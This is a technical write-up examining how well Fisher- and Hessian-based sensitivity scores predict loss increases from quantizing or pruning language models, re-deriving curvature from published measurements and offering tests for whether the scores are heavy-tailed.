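The measurements at partial steps show why the local approximation failed, which the integral's accuracy can't show because the integral is correct whatever the shape of the loss. Hu and colleagues did not do the following calculation, but it needs only their published figures. If the loss is quadratic along the line, subtracting the slope term from the actual rise and dividing the result by the square of the step fraction should give the same number for every step, and that number is the true curvature term.

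| Fraction of the step | Actual rise (millionths) | Slope term (millionths) | Difference (millionths) | Difference ÷ fraction² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 892 | 99,108 | 0.099 |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 89.2 | 911 | 0.091 |
| 0.05 | 273 | 44.6 | 228 | 0.091 |
| 0.01 | 18.1 | 8.92 | 9.18 | 0.092 |
| 0.005 | 6.68 | 4.46 | 2.22 | 0.089 |

The last column hardly changes while the step grows 200-fold, so the loss is nearly quadratic all the way to the quantized weights. Higher-order terms add only about 8 per cent at the full step. With the right curvature, the local approximation would have predicted a rise of about 0.092, close to the actual 0.100. The true curvature term is 0.091, but the estimate was 0.00006, which is too small by a factor of about 1,500. The table leaves out a fraction of 0.001, where the reported rise is only four times the smallest difference that a 32-bit loss can represent.

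This also explains why the slope term seemed more accurate at small steps. Any smooth function is nearly straight over a short enough distance. The slope and curvature terms are equal at about one hundredth of the step, and even there the slope term gives only half of the actual rise.

A nearly quadratic loss also reduces the computation needed for the integral, because for an exactly quadratic loss one gradient at the midpoint of the line gives the exact rise. Hu and colleagues' printed formula takes the gradient at the end of each interval, which would overshoot by about 0.1/N, or 0.025 with 4 points. Their reported errors are much smaller, so they probably used other points. Midpoints are a better choice for implementing the method.

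### Why the curvature estimate was too small

Hu and colleagues estimated the Hessian of the loss as the negative of the empirical Fisher matrix. The minus sign is wrong because it belongs to the Hessian of the log-likelihood, and the loss is the negative log-likelihood. As Sun notes, a Fisher matrix is positive semidefinite, so ½δᵀFδ can't be negative, yet all of Hu and colleagues' curvature terms are. Correcting the sign makes little difference, raising the predicted total from 0.00083 to 0.00095.

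The error is probably this large because they averaged gradients too early. Their loss is an average over tokens, since the rise of 0.1024 matches the logarithm of the ratio between two perplexities they report, 11.30 after quantization and 10.20 before. If they put the gradient of this average straight into the Fisher formula, they averaged the gradients of all the tokens in a sequence before squaring, so gradients of opposite sign cancelled. *Not How Many, But Which* (2026), a study of which parameters to train when adapting a model, gives the amount lost as the variance of the gradients, which is the average squared gradient minus the square of the average gradient. If T unrelated gradients average out to about zero, the square of their average is about T times too small.

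Hu and colleagues' SqueezeLLM settings use sequences of 2,048 tokens, which is close to the factor of 1,500 by which their estimate falls short. Multiplying the estimate by 2,048 gives 0.124, about a third above the measured 0.091. They appear not to have published code that would show whether sequence length explains the shortfall. The remaining gap could have several causes, such as using real text instead of answers drawn from the model. *Align, Then Correct* (2026), which presents a method for repairing heavily quantized models, avoids this problem by computing the products of gradients for each token separately and then averaging them.

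The estimate also leaves out curvature between layers, since the figure for the whole model is the sum of the 16 single-layer figures. This omission can't account for much of the gap, because the actual single-layer rises add up to 0.093, so interactions between layers contribute only about 7 per cent of the total rise.

### The same test on other models

Lu and Ni (2026), in *How Far Does Second-Order Linear Response Predict Quantization Mismatch?*, ran a more careful version of the check, setting most of their predictions and pass marks before measuring. They measured the KL divergence between the original and the quantized model, which equals the average rise in loss on text that the original model wrote. On average, no other model can predict this text better, so the slope term vanishes and only ½δᵀFδ remains. They estimated this term from the diagonal of the Fisher matrix, using the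 gradient of each whole sequence's log-likelihood. That log-likelihood is a sum over tokens, not an average, so the estimate keeps the factor T.

On Qwen3-8B, shrinking the rounding errors to an eighth of their size changed the ratio of measured to predicted damage by no more than 5 per cent. At 4 bits, this model's KL divergence was 29.7 per sequence of 256 tokens, or 0.116 per token. That is slightly more than the rise in Hu and colleagues' experiment, and the quadratic approximation still held.

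The absolute predictions were less reliable because a few sequences dominated the average. The top 5 per cent of sequences supplied up to 24 per cent of the prediction, and on Qwen3-8B the ratio of measured to predicted damage ranged from 0.56 to 0.88 depending on the text sample. Dropping the top 5 per cent of both the measured and the predicted values helped. On Qwen3-4B and OLMo-2-7B, which were not used to choose this rule, 10 of 12 ratios then fell within 15 per cent of 1.

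Lu and Ni also found cases where the prediction failed. Repeating the test with smaller parameter changes helps to identify the cause. *BARQ* (2026), a paper on low-bit quantization, splits the error of a quadratic prediction into a neglected slope, a wrong curvature and a remainder that grows with the cube of the change's size. As the change gets smaller, the remainder shrinks relative to the curvature term, while a wrong curvature throws that term off by the same factor at every size. Sudden jumps in behaviour follow neither pattern.

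| Model and precision | Measured ÷ predicted, full step | Measured ÷ predicted, smaller step | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B, 4 bits | 1.35 | 1.05 at an eighth | Higher-order terms |
| Llama 3.2 1B, 4 bits (curvature term only, sign ignored) | about 1,640 | about 1,500 at a tenth | Wrong scale of the curvature |
| Qwen3-32B, 4 bits | 5.2 | 4.0 at a quarter | Missing off-diagonal terms |
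| Qwen3-30B-A3B, 8 bits | 4.1 | 27 at a quarter | Jumps between experts |

In Qwen3-32B, nearly all of the damage that the diagonal estimate missed came from one weight matrix in the last layer. Quantizing that matrix alone produced a KL divergence of 196 per sequence, about as much as quantizing the whole model (193). The diagonal estimate adds up the squares of the separate effects, g_i²δ_i², which is right on average if their signs are unrelated. But if two effects of size 1 have the same sign, the sum of their squares is 2, while the square of their sum is 4. In this matrix, the rounding errors in two of 25,600 input columns lined up with the gradient. Lu and Ni found no evidence of this alignment in the weights or the rounding errors alone. Squaring the total effect of each matrix, instead of each weight's effect, closed most of the gap without an extra pass over the data.

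Qwen3-30B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks, or "experts". Even a slight change to the weights can send a token to different experts, so the damage doesn't shrink with the square of the change's size, and a quadratic prediction becomes less accurate as the changes get smaller. Lu and Ni treat this result as an observation because their planned control failed.

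Low-precision arithmetic can also make the prediction inaccurate. When Lu and Ni computed gradients in bf16, a common 16-bit format, a single sequence contributed up to 1,582 times its correct value, and a few such sequences made the predicted damage about four times too high. Using 32-bit arithmetic in the lower half of the network's backward pass removed most of the error.

### Networks that are sure of their answers

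Hu and colleagues' explanation does apply to some networks. *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* (2026) finds that the Fisher scores of weights fall almost to zero once a network gives the right answer with high confidence, even though the network still depends on those weights.

Suppose a classifier chooses between two answers using a single weight of 10 and an input of 1, and so gives the right answer a probability of 0.99995. The gradient's size and the curvature are both about 0.000045. The local approximation predicts that deleting the weight will raise the loss by 0.0027. Deleting it actually reduces the classifier to guessing and raises the loss by 0.69, about 255 times the prediction. If we shrink the weight by only a tenth, the actual rise is 1.15 times the prediction. The curvature is correct here, so the prediction for deletion fails because the step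 is too large for the approximation.

This is mostly a risk for classifiers that fit their training data almost perfectly. It is less of a risk for a language model with a loss of 2.3 per token, because most of that model's predictions are far from certain.

### Scores that change during compression

A score that predicts damage to the original model can still fail partway through compression. Li and colleagues quantized Gemma2-9B to 3 bits, restored one layer at a time to 16 bits and measured how much the loss fell. Gradients from the original model did not rank the layers correctly, and neither did two second-order scores, one based on the Fisher information and the other on the layers' inputs. A constant scaling error can't explain this, because it wouldn't change the ranking.

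Gradients taken at the quantized weights ranked the layers correctly, and did so on Llama3-8B and Qwen3-8B too, where the most sensitive layers are in different places. They overestimated the gains, as we would expect if the loss is quadratic. The slope would then be steepest at the quantized weights and fall towards zero on the way back to the original weights, so for a layer that doesn't interact with the others, the estimate would be twice the true gain.

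Li and colleagues also recomputed the gradients as their method moved bits from one block of weights to another, which consistently worked better than keeping the gradients from the first round. However, gradients become unreliable when most of the model is down to 1 bit, so the starting point cannot be that coarse. In another test, giving one layer an extra bit helped less when the other layers were already more precise. The harm from several coarse layers therefore compounds, which matches the direction of the 7 per cent interaction in Llama 3.2 1B.

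The usual reason for ignoring the slope term is that training has brought the gradient close to zero, but this also stops being true during compression. *First-Order Error Matters* (2025) makes this point about methods that quantize a matrix one column at a time and adjust the remaining columns to compensate. Each adjustment moves those columns further from their trained values. *SignRoundV2* (2025) likewise computes its gradients at the quantized weights.

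### How the calibration set affects the scores

The amount of calibration text needed depends on how the scores will be used, and a rough ranking needs little. *Not How Many, But Which* reports that the highest-scoring parameters from 50 examples overlap by at least 97 per cent with those from 100, because the top scores are 100 to 1,000 times the median and moderate noise can't reorder them. *Structural Pruning of Large Vision Language Models* (2026) reports that when parts of LLaVA-v1.5-7B, a model that handles images and text, were removed, performance improved with more calibration samples up to about 15 and then levelled off.

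Finer decisions need more data. *Two For The Price Of One* (2026) deleted half the weights of two language models and measured perplexity on WikiText-2, a standard test text:

| Calibration sequences | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 15.5 | 17.2 |
| 64 | 14.6 | 16.8 |
| 128 | 14.2 | 16.1 |
| 256 | 13.8 | 16.1 |

Predicting the amount of damage is harder still, especially if the same sample also decides which weights to compress. When Lu and Ni used only eight sequences to choose which layers to store at 4 bits, their method chose layers that looked harmless by luck. They estimate that this made the damage 16 to 44 per cent higher than predicted. With 256 sequences, it was about 2 per cent higher.

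Adding more calibration text can't make up for using the wrong kind. *Structural Pruning of Large Vision Language Models* takes the levelling-off at 15 samples as evidence that importance is a property of the model and depends little on particular examples. But *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning* (2026) deleted 60 per cent of a model's weights and found that its mathematics score was 52.2 after calibration on mathematical problems and 14.5 after calibration on C4, a collection of web text, although C4 gave better results on general abilities. Average accuracy on two commonsense tests differed by less than 3 points across four calibration sets, so anyone who looked only at that average would have missed the effect.

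It is less clear which features of the text matter. *NIRVANA* (2025) found that adding examples did not reliably improve pruning. Its results suggest that the activations a text produces may matter more than whether it reads well.

### A checking procedure

1. Decide exactly which weights to change and by how much, and record the predicted rise in loss per token before measuring anything. Square the gradients token by token, or sum them over each sequence, square the sum and divide by the number of tokens. Use 32-bit gradients, or compare a sample of sequences against them.
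2. Measure the loss before and after on text from outside the calibration set, with the same software and hardware settings. Lu and Ni found that merely changing the order in which the hardware adds numbers produced a KL divergence of about 0.2 per sequence.
3. Repeat the measurement with the change scaled to a half, a quarter and an eighth. To scale a deletion, multiply the weights by 1/2, 3/4 and 7/8 instead of by zero. Subtract the slope term, divide by the squared fraction and see whether the result stays constant and agrees with the predicted curvature term.
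4. Change equally large groups of high-scoring, low-scoring and randomly chosen weights. The damage should follow the scores. Then change the groups together and compare the result with the sum of the separate rises.
5. Recompute the scores on a second sample of the same kind of text and on a different kind, and report each ability separately.
6. During compression, recompute the scores after each round and repeat the check at the precision or sparsity that the finished model will have.

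## Testing whether the scores are heavy-tailed

Scores can be very uneven without being heavy-tailed. Suppose a layer's weights are normally distributed, as they are in many networks before training, and all have the same Fisher information, so that each score depends only on the square of the weight. The top 10 per cent of the weights then account for 44 per cent of the total score, and the bottom half for 7 per cent. Yet the upper tail of a squared normal variable falls off about as fast as an exponential, and this unevenness exists before any training. Showing that training produced a heavy tail therefore requires ruling out both a thin-tailed distribution and unevenness that was already there.

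### The tests in order

The first step is to count the scores that are exactly zero, because they have no logarithm and can drop out of later plots unnoticed. *LCA* (Lan, Liu and colleagues, 2019) found that in a small network that recognises handwritten digits, about 20 per cent of the parameters typically had no effect on the loss, mostly because they multiply pixels that are always blank. Zeros can also come from units that never switch on, or from gradients too small for a 16-bit format to represent. If 20 per cent of the scores are zero, the top 1 per cent of the weights is the top 1.25 per cent of the non-zero ones, and 1.25 per cent is the figure to use in the formulas below.

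The next step is to plot a histogram of the logarithms of the remaining scores, because on an ordinary axis nearly all of them would fall into the first bar. On a logarithmic axis, lognormal scores form a symmetric bell, Pareto scores start abruptly at their minimum and trail off to the right, and exponential scores trail off to the left.

The next step is to plot the fraction of weights whose score exceeds x against x, with both axes logarithmic. In the upper tail, a power law gives a straight line and a lognormal gives a curve that bends downwards. The bend is hard to see over a short range, so a line that looks straight is weak evidence of a power law.

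The fourth step is to compute top shares and the effective number of weights. The effective number is the square of the scores' sum, divided by the sum of their squares. If n weights have equal scores and the rest have zero, the effective number is n. For the four weights P, Q, R and S in the earlier table of Wanda scores, the effective number is 2.8, or 2.0 if we square the scores first.

| Distribution | Upper tail, both axes logarithmic | Share held by the top fraction p | Effective number ÷ number of weights |
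|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | Plunges | p(1 − ln p) | 1/2 |
| Lognormal | Bends downwards gradually | Φ(σ − z_p) | e^(−σ²) |
| Pareto | Straight, with slope −α | p^(1 − 1/α), if α > 1 | α(α − 2)/(α − 1)², if α > 2 |

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, and z_p is the value that it exceeds with probability p. To derive the lognormal formula, we count each weight in proportion to its score, which shifts the normal distribution of log scores up by σ standard deviations without changing its shape. The top fraction p of the weights lies more than z_p standard deviations above the original mean. The share of the shifted distribution above that point is Φ(σ − z_p), so these weights hold that share of the total score. For a Pareto distribution with a minimum score of 1, a fraction x^(−α) of the weights scores above x, and these weights hold x^(1−α) of the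 total. Substituting p for x^(−α) gives the formula in the table.

If alpha is 2 or less, the few largest scores dominate the sum of squares, and the effective number becomes a smaller fraction of the network as the network grows. Comparing that fraction between a small and a large model would then be misleading.

Ecologists use the effective number to measure the diversity of species. *Effective Model Pruning* (Wang, Guralnik et al., 2026) uses it to decide how much of a network to keep. The method rounds the effective number down, keeps that many of the highest-scoring components and deletes the rest. This removed between 43 and 62 per cent of each of four image classifiers and changed their loss by at most about 0.1. But the number of components deleted depends only on the shape of the score distribution. If the scores are the sizes of normally distributed weights, the method deletes 36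 per cent of the weights (1 − 2/π), whether or not the network has redundant ones.

The fifth step is to fit several distributions to the same scores. Researchers usually follow a procedure that Clauset, Shalizi and Newman published in 2009. It picks the threshold above which a power law fits best, and estimates alpha by maximum likelihood instead of drawing a line through the tail plot. The power law should be compared with at least a lognormal, an exponential and a Weibull distribution. In a Weibull distribution, the chance of exceeding x is exp(−(x/λ)^k), where λ sets the scale. A k of 1 gives an exponential, and a k below 1 gives a tail heavier than any exponential but lighter than any power law.

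The sixth step is to compare the likelihoods of the power law and its rival. For each score above the threshold, we take the logarithm of the probability density under each distribution and subtract the rival's value from the power law's. A positive sum of these differences favours the power law. To judge whether chance could explain the sum, we divide it by the standard deviation of the differences times the square root of their number. A result above about 2 or below about −2 is unlikely to be due to chance. This rule doesn't work when one distribution is a special case of the other, because the more general one can never fit worse.

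The last step is to repeat all of this on the same network with its initial weights, using the same score and calibration set. Initial weights are available for some public models, including the Pythia family of language models. *A Two-Parameter Weibull Framework for Diagnosing Transformer Weight Distributions* (Ding, 2026) makes a similar comparison for the sizes of the weights, not their sensitivity. Normally distributed initial weights give a Weibull shape parameter k of about 1.20. In 12 trained language models, the median k of the feed-forward matrices, which hold most of the weights, was still between 1.186 and 1.204. The query and key matrices, which set how strongly tokens influence one another, changed more, with a median fall in k of 0.07. Without the initial value of 1.20, a reader couldn't tell which of these shapes came from training. But Ding discards the largest and smallest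 10 per cent of each matrix before fitting, so the result describes the bulk of the weights and can't show whether a few extreme ones have appeared.

### Three published shares

In their study of quantization damage, Hu and colleagues also report how much of the total estimated damage the highest-scoring weights hold. They don't name the model beside these figures, but the surrounding tests use Llama 3.2 1B. Each score is the average size of the gradient on the way to the quantized weights, times the size of the rounding error. Hu and colleagues fitted no distribution, so the last four columns below are new calculations from their three shares:

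| Top weights | Share of damage | Share if exponential | Lognormal σ | Weibull k | Pareto α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15% | 4.5% | 1.1% | 1.28 | 0.49 | 1.91 |
| 0.71% | 11.3% | 4.2% | 1.24 | 0.54 | 1.79 |
| 5.25% | 34.1% | 20.7% | 1.21 | 0.62 | 1.58 |

A standard normal variable exceeds 2.97 with a probability of 0.15 per cent and is below −1.69 with a probability of 4.5 per cent. For the top 0.15 per cent, therefore, σ − 2.97 = −1.69, so σ is 1.28. For the Pareto distribution, the logarithm of the share divided by the logarithm of the fraction equals 1 − 1/α. This ratio is 0.476, so α is 1.91.

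If one of these distributions described all the scores, its parameter would be the same in every row. Sigma is nearly constant, falling by 5 per cent while the fraction of weights grows 35-fold. Alpha falls by 17 per cent and k rises by 28 per cent. The top weights also hold far more than they would under an exponential distribution, so the tail is heavy over this range.

Under the lognormal with a sigma of 1.25, the bottom half of the weights accounts for about 11 per cent of the estimated damage. The effective number is 21 per cent of the weights, and the top 21 per cent account for about two thirds of the damage. The damage is uneven, but far from concentrated in a handful of weights. Squaring the scores would double sigma and cut the effective number to 0.2 per cent of the weights.

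The figures for the bottom half and the effective number are extrapolated from the top 5 per cent of weights. A Pareto distribution with an alpha of 1.58 matches the last row equally well and puts 22 per cent of the damage in the bottom half. If the scores are available, adding up those in the bottom half gives its share directly.

The Pareto column also assumes that every weight follows the power law, but people who claim a power law usually mean only the tail. We can avoid this assumption by comparing pairs of rows, because within a Pareto tail the ratio of two top shares equals the ratio of the two fractions raised to the power 1 − 1/α. The top 0.15 and 0.71 per cent give an alpha of 2.4, and the top 0.71 and 5.25 per cent give 2.2. A power law would give the same alpha for both pairs, and a lognormal with a sigma of 1.25 would give 2.7 and 2.3, so the measured tail is between the two.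 From these three shares we can rule out a power law for all the weights, but not an approximate power law among the top 5 per cent.

### The Hill estimator

The Hill estimator is a common way to measure alpha. Choose a threshold u, take the m scores above it, and compute

α̂ = m / Σ ln(x_i / u)

In a Pareto tail, ln(x/u) follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1/α, where x is a score above the threshold u. We can therefore estimate α by dividing the number of scores above the threshold by the sum of their logarithms ln(x/u). If three scores are 2, 4 and 8 times the threshold, the logarithms add up to 4.16 and the estimate is 3/4.16, or 0.72.

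The trouble is that the formula gives a number for any data. Applied to a lognormal distribution with a sigma of 1.25, which has no alpha, it gives a different answer at each threshold:

| Weights above the threshold | Top 10% | Top 1% | Top 0.1% | Top 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hill estimate | 1.7 | 2.4 | 2.9 | 3.3 |

In a layer of a million weights, the top 1 per cent contains m = 10,000 scores, so an estimated alpha of 2.36 has a usual standard error, α̂/√m, of about 0.02. Someone who tried only this threshold could trust the estimate because its error is small, even if the scores didn't follow a power law. Exponential scores, which have no power-law tail, would still give an estimate of about 5.5 at the same threshold. A Hill plot helps avoid this mistake by showing the estimate at many thresholds, with a long flat stretch if the scores follow a real power law.

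*Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices* (Thamm, Staats and Rosenow, 2022) uses Hill plots to retest earlier claims that the singular values of trained weight matrices have power-law tails. Singular values describe whole matrices, not single weights, but the same mistakes are possible when testing sensitivity scores. Thamm and colleagues studied three small networks that they trained on CIFAR-10 and large image classifiers that others had trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. They first compared trained matrices with random ones. After training, most singular values still had the statistics of a random matrix, and only the largest departed from these.

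Thamm and colleagues plotted the squared singular values of a network with three hidden layers of 512 units on logarithmic axes, and the tail looked like a plausible power law. But the Hill plot had no flat stretch, so it gave no evidence of one. They also found no evidence of a power law in the Hill plots for a larger network of the same type or for two convolutional networks. The plot for VGG19, one of the ImageNet classifiers, settled near an exponent of 1 for intermediate values and then moved to about 2 for the largest, so a study of only one of these ranges would have reported a clean exponent.

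Thamm and colleagues then ran the test of Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, which fits a power law to the data, generates artificial data sets from the fit (here 2,500), and refits each one. The p-value is the fraction of artificial data sets that lie further from their own fits than the real data do from theirs. A small p-value means that the power law describes the data poorly. The test rejected the power law in six of eight cases. VGG19 passed narrowly, with a p-value of 0.059, but a likelihood comparison favoured a truncated power law, which is a power law multiplied by an exponential cut-off. Thamm and colleagues concluded that the fitted exponent is a rough way to characterise a spectrum and not a genuine property of its tail.

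A 512-by-512 matrix has only 512 singular values, so a test that fails to reject a power law provides little support for one. With a hundred million sensitivity scores, however, even a trivial misfit produces a tiny p-value, and tests reject every simple distribution. The scores also aren't independent, because weights that share an input share its activation, and this makes the p-values look more decisive than they are. For a large network, it is more informative to report the share of total sensitivity held by the top-scoring weights beside the share the fitted distribution predicts.

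### False tails from noise

Noise in the scores can be mistaken for differences between weights. Sun shows that if a Hutchinson estimate uses normally distributed multipliers instead of random signs, a single estimate equals the true Fisher information times the square of a standard normal variable.

Suppose that every weight in a network had the same Fisher information. With one such estimate per weight, the top 10 per cent of weights would still hold 44 per cent of the total, and the effective number of weights would be a third of the actual number. The logarithms of the scores would have a standard deviation of 2.2. Someone who took this as sigma would report a more uneven network than the lognormal fit gives for Llama 3.2 1B, even though all the weights mattered equally.

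Averaging over batches quickly reduces the effect of noise. If J batches contribute equally and each has its own random multipliers, the noise divides the true effective number by about 1 + 2/J, which is 3 for one batch, 1.2 for ten and less than 1.02 for 128. At 128 batches, the standard deviation of the log scores from noise alone drops to 0.13.

More random multipliers can't fix a shortage of text. Sharma, Muralidhar and colleagues (2024), in *Information Guided Regularization for Fine-tuning Language Models*, computed empirical Fisher scores for BERT, an early language model, on all of WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They then correlated these scores with scores from random parts of the collection:

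| Part of the text used | Correlation, top 5% of parameters | Correlation, top 0.25% of parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| 1% | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.29 |

The scores at the very top, which matter most for a claim about tails, were the least stable.

We also overstate the share of the top 1 per cent of weights if we choose them by their noisy scores and then add up those same scores, because some of them scored high by chance. To avoid this selection effect, we can choose the weights with one half of the calibration text and compute their share from the other half. If the differences between weights were pure noise, the share would fall to 1 per cent.

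### False tails from pooling

Pooling the scores from layers of different sizes can produce a heavy tail even if no single layer has one. In the earlier example, one layer has 10,000 weights and another has a million, with an average score a hundred times lower. If all the scores within each layer are equal, the top 1 per cent of the pooled weights account for half the total score, and the effective number is only 4 per cent of the weights. Pooling many layers can even produce an exact power-law (Pareto) tail, if the scores in each layer are exponential and the rates of those exponentials follow a gamma distribution.

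Whether differences between layers should count as part of the tail depends on the question. They matter to someone who deletes the lowest-scoring weights across a whole network. A test of whether a few weights dominate within a layer should divide each score by its layer's average before pooling, or treat the layers separately. With raw Fisher scores, some of the difference between layers may come from rescaling alone.

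We can estimate how much pooling matters for Llama 3.2 1B from the average damage scores that Hu and colleagues list for seven weight matrices in each of four layers. Within a layer, the highest average is up to about four times the lowest. The value matrices have the highest averages, but they are among the smallest matrices, so they add little to the overall spread. If the scores within each matrix have a similar spread, and we weight each matrix by its size, differences between the 28 averages account for only about 7 per cent of the variance of the log scores, and the rest comes from differences between weights of the same matrix.

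### Measured distributions

Sun's histograms are a good template for a first look at a network because they show exact Fisher scores, with no estimation noise. They have a logarithmic axis, a separate bar at the left edge for zeros, and one panel for each part of the network. They cover five models, including DistilBERT, a small language model, and EfficientNet-B0, an image classifier. The distributions vary greatly between tasks. Sun tested DistilBERT after fine-tuning it to classify the sentiment of sentences, and also with a random final layer. The random final layer had the highest Fisher scores of any part of the network, but in fine-tuned models the final layer's scores were comparatively low. So a pooled histogram of a network with a new final layer would show a bump on the right that disappears after training.

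Sun doesn't fit a distribution to the scores, but each panel gives the overall average and marks the median and 95th percentile of the non-zero scores, which is enough for a rough check. If the non-zero scores are lognormal, σ is ln(95th percentile / median) / 1.645, and their average should be e^(σ²/2) times their median. For example, if the 95th percentile were 100 times the median, σ would be 2.8 and the average should be about 50 times the median. A much larger average would mean that the tail is heavier than a lognormal's.

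Sharma and colleagues counted the parameters with Fisher scores of at least 0.01 in three language models. These made up 0.001 per cent of the parameters in BERT, 0.02 per cent in GPT-2 and 0.0009 per cent in T5. These figures can't establish how concentrated the scores are, because they don't give the share of the total score that these parameters hold. The threshold is also absolute, so multiplying every score by ten would put more parameters above it without changing the shape of the distribution.

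In their other, more informative experiment, Sharma and colleagues disturbed the BERT parameters with the highest scores and plotted the loss around the trained model. Disturbing the top 0.25 per cent distorted the loss about as much as disturbing the top 40 per cent. If damage is proportional to the summed scores, and "about as much" means at least nine tenths, a lognormal distribution of scores would need a sigma of about 4. Fisher scores are averages of squared gradients, so their square roots, which measure typical gradient size, would have a sigma of about 2, compared with 1.25 for the damage scores in Llama 3.2 1B. The comparison is loose because they judged the similarity from plots, but it suggests a much more uneven distribution in BERT.

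Lan and colleagues measured how much each parameter contributed to learning in four small networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. This is different from the parameter's sensitivity in a finished network. At every training step, they multiplied each parameter's movement by its gradient on the whole training set, with a correction for curvature, so that the products added up to the change in loss. A negative product means the parameter's movement lowered the loss. In a typical step, only slightly more than half of the non-zero products were negative.

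The products were heavy-tailed in both directions. The tails contributed about three times as much as they would have under a normal distribution, and a Weibull distribution with a k below 1 described the products better. Lan and colleagues also report an excess kurtosis of 10,420. Excess kurtosis measures how much extreme values dominate, and it is zero for a normal distribution. But it is 6 for an exponential distribution, which isn't heavy-tailed, so a value above zero doesn't establish a heavy tail. When they averaged the kurtosis over separate intervals of training, it was 2,141. Parameters contribute far more in the first steps than in later ones, so much of the larger figure probably comes from pooling early and late steps.

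## Finding out why most weights have little influence

Several mechanisms can make some weights matter far more than others, and more than one can act in the same network. Some act on single weights, while others act on combinations of weights. The second kind is harder to interpret because a network can have a few dominant combinations even when all its weights have the same score.

### Products of uneven factors

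On one input, a weight's gradient is the product of the activation it multiplies and the backpropagated error, which is the rate at which the loss changes with the receiving unit's summed input. The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so if the two factors vary independently, the variances of their logarithms add. If each logarithm has a standard deviation of 0.9, the logarithm of the gradient's magnitude has a standard deviation (sigma) of √(0.81 + 0.81), or about 1.27. A sum of many independent terms tends towards a normal distribution, so a product of many independent factors tends towards a lognormal.

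We can combine the effective numbers of independent factors in a similar way, by multiplying them as fractions of the weights. The damage scores for Llama 3.2 1B had an effective number of about 21 per cent, and each score was a gradient size times a rounding error. If the rounding errors are spread evenly between zero and some maximum, their effective number is 75 per cent. That leaves 28 per cent for the gradients, which corresponds to a sigma of about 1.13. An activation and a backpropagated error with sigmas of 0.8 each would produce this.

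Gradients are already uneven before training. In a wide ReLU network with random weights, about half the units in each hidden layer are off for any given input. A weight between two hidden layers has a gradient of zero unless the units at both ends are on, so about three quarters of these gradients are zero. The others are products of two roughly normal numbers. The effective number of the squared gradients is 1/36 of the weights, and their tail is heavy, falling off roughly like a Weibull distribution with k = 1/2. But averaging over many inputs evens this out, because different inputs switch on different units. For the averaged scores to stay very uneven, some units must be more active, or matter more to the loss, on most inputs.

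Chmiel, Ben-Uri and colleagues (2020), in *Neural gradients are near-lognormal*, measured the backpropagated errors in four image classifiers and in BERT on two language tasks. They left out the zeros, fitted a normal and a lognormal distribution to the rest, and found the largest gap between the measured and fitted cumulative distributions. The gap was 0.22 to 0.46 for the normal and 0.02 to 0.07 for the lognormal.

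The sigmas they report for image classifiers range from 2.5 to 5.5. Their formulas appear to use base-2 logarithms, so in natural logarithms the range is about 1.7 to 3.8, compared with 1.1 for normally distributed errors. We can't put these figures directly into the sum above, because they include variation between images. An image that the network already classifies confidently has tiny errors everywhere. A weight's score averages over images, which removes that part of the spread.

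Each layer that an error passes through also multiplies it by another matrix. Hanin and Nica (2018), in *Products of Many Large Random Matrices and Gradients in Deep Neural Networks*, proved that for random ReLU networks the squared length of a vector sent through all the layers is approximately lognormal. The variance of its logarithm is about 5 times the depth divided by the width. This is 2.5 for 50 layers of 100 units but only 0.1 for 20 layers of 1,000, so the effect is small in wide networks. It also scales all the errors in a layer together, so it can explain differences between networks or layers, but not between weights in the same layer.

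To measure how much each factor contributes in a trained network, one could record the mean squared activation of every sending unit and the mean squared error of every receiving unit. For each weight, the product of the two should be close to the Fisher score. Replacing every unit's error with its layer's average and recomputing sigma would then show how much of the spread comes from the activations alone.

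### When likely words respond alike

Another mechanism is specific to language models. A model gives every possible next token a number called a logit and converts the logits into probabilities. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher* (Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng, 2026) uses this fact to rewrite a weight's Fisher score at one position in a text as a variance. If j_a is the rate at which the logit of token a changes with the weight, the score is the variance of j_a when we draw a from the model's predicted probabilities.

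Suppose that, for their example text "She drank a cup of", the model gives "tea" a probability of 0.6 and "coffee" 0.4. A weight that raises both logits at a rate of 2 has a score of zero. If it raises only the logit of "tea" at that rate, its score is 0.96. If it instead raises only the logit of a word with probability 0.001, its score is 0.004. So a weight can strongly affect the logits and still score low, either because it moves the logits of all the likely words together or because it moves only those of unlikely words.

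Zhang and colleagues report that the logits of likely tokens tend to respond alike when a weight changes. This explains why scores are low, but not why they are uneven. A heavy tail requires a few weights to shift the likely tokens' logits by different amounts, while most weights shift them by similar amounts. One test is to shuffle the probabilities among the tokens while keeping each weight's effects on the logits fixed. If the low scores rise much more than the high ones, the unevenness is partly due to how the probabilities are matched to the effects.

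A low Fisher score also limits a weight's gradient in later training. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for several ways of training a model further, a weight's expected gradient is at most the square root of its Fisher score times a factor that is the same for all weights. In Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which they trained on mathematics with reinforcement learning, the top 1 per cent of weights by Fisher score included 47 per cent of the top 1 per cent by gradient. Training only the top 0.1 per cent gave 85 per cent of the improvement from training every weight, and training the top 5 per cent gave 99 per cent. Training random sets of the same size worked much less well. But the limit applies to the gradient at a single step. Optimisers such as Adam divide each gradient by its recent size, so they can still move a low-scoring weight a long way.

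### Directions and single weights

Most of the remaining theory is about the eigenvalues of the Fisher matrix or the Hessian. An eigenvector of the Fisher matrix is a direction in which many weights change at once in fixed proportions. Its eigenvalue measures how strongly the network's output responds to a step in that direction. A single weight's score is a diagonal entry of the matrix.

A model whose output is the sum of two weights has the matrix [[1, 1], [1, 1]]. Each weight's score is its diagonal entry, so both weights score 1. But the eigenvalues are 2, for changing both weights equally, and 0, for raising one and lowering the other by the same amount. If the output were the sum of a million weights, every weight would still score 1, but one eigenvalue would be a million and the other 999,999 would be zero.

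The opposite can't happen, because the diagonal is never more uneven than the eigenvalues. Each diagonal entry is a weighted average of the eigenvalues:

F_ii = Σ_k λ_k v_ki²

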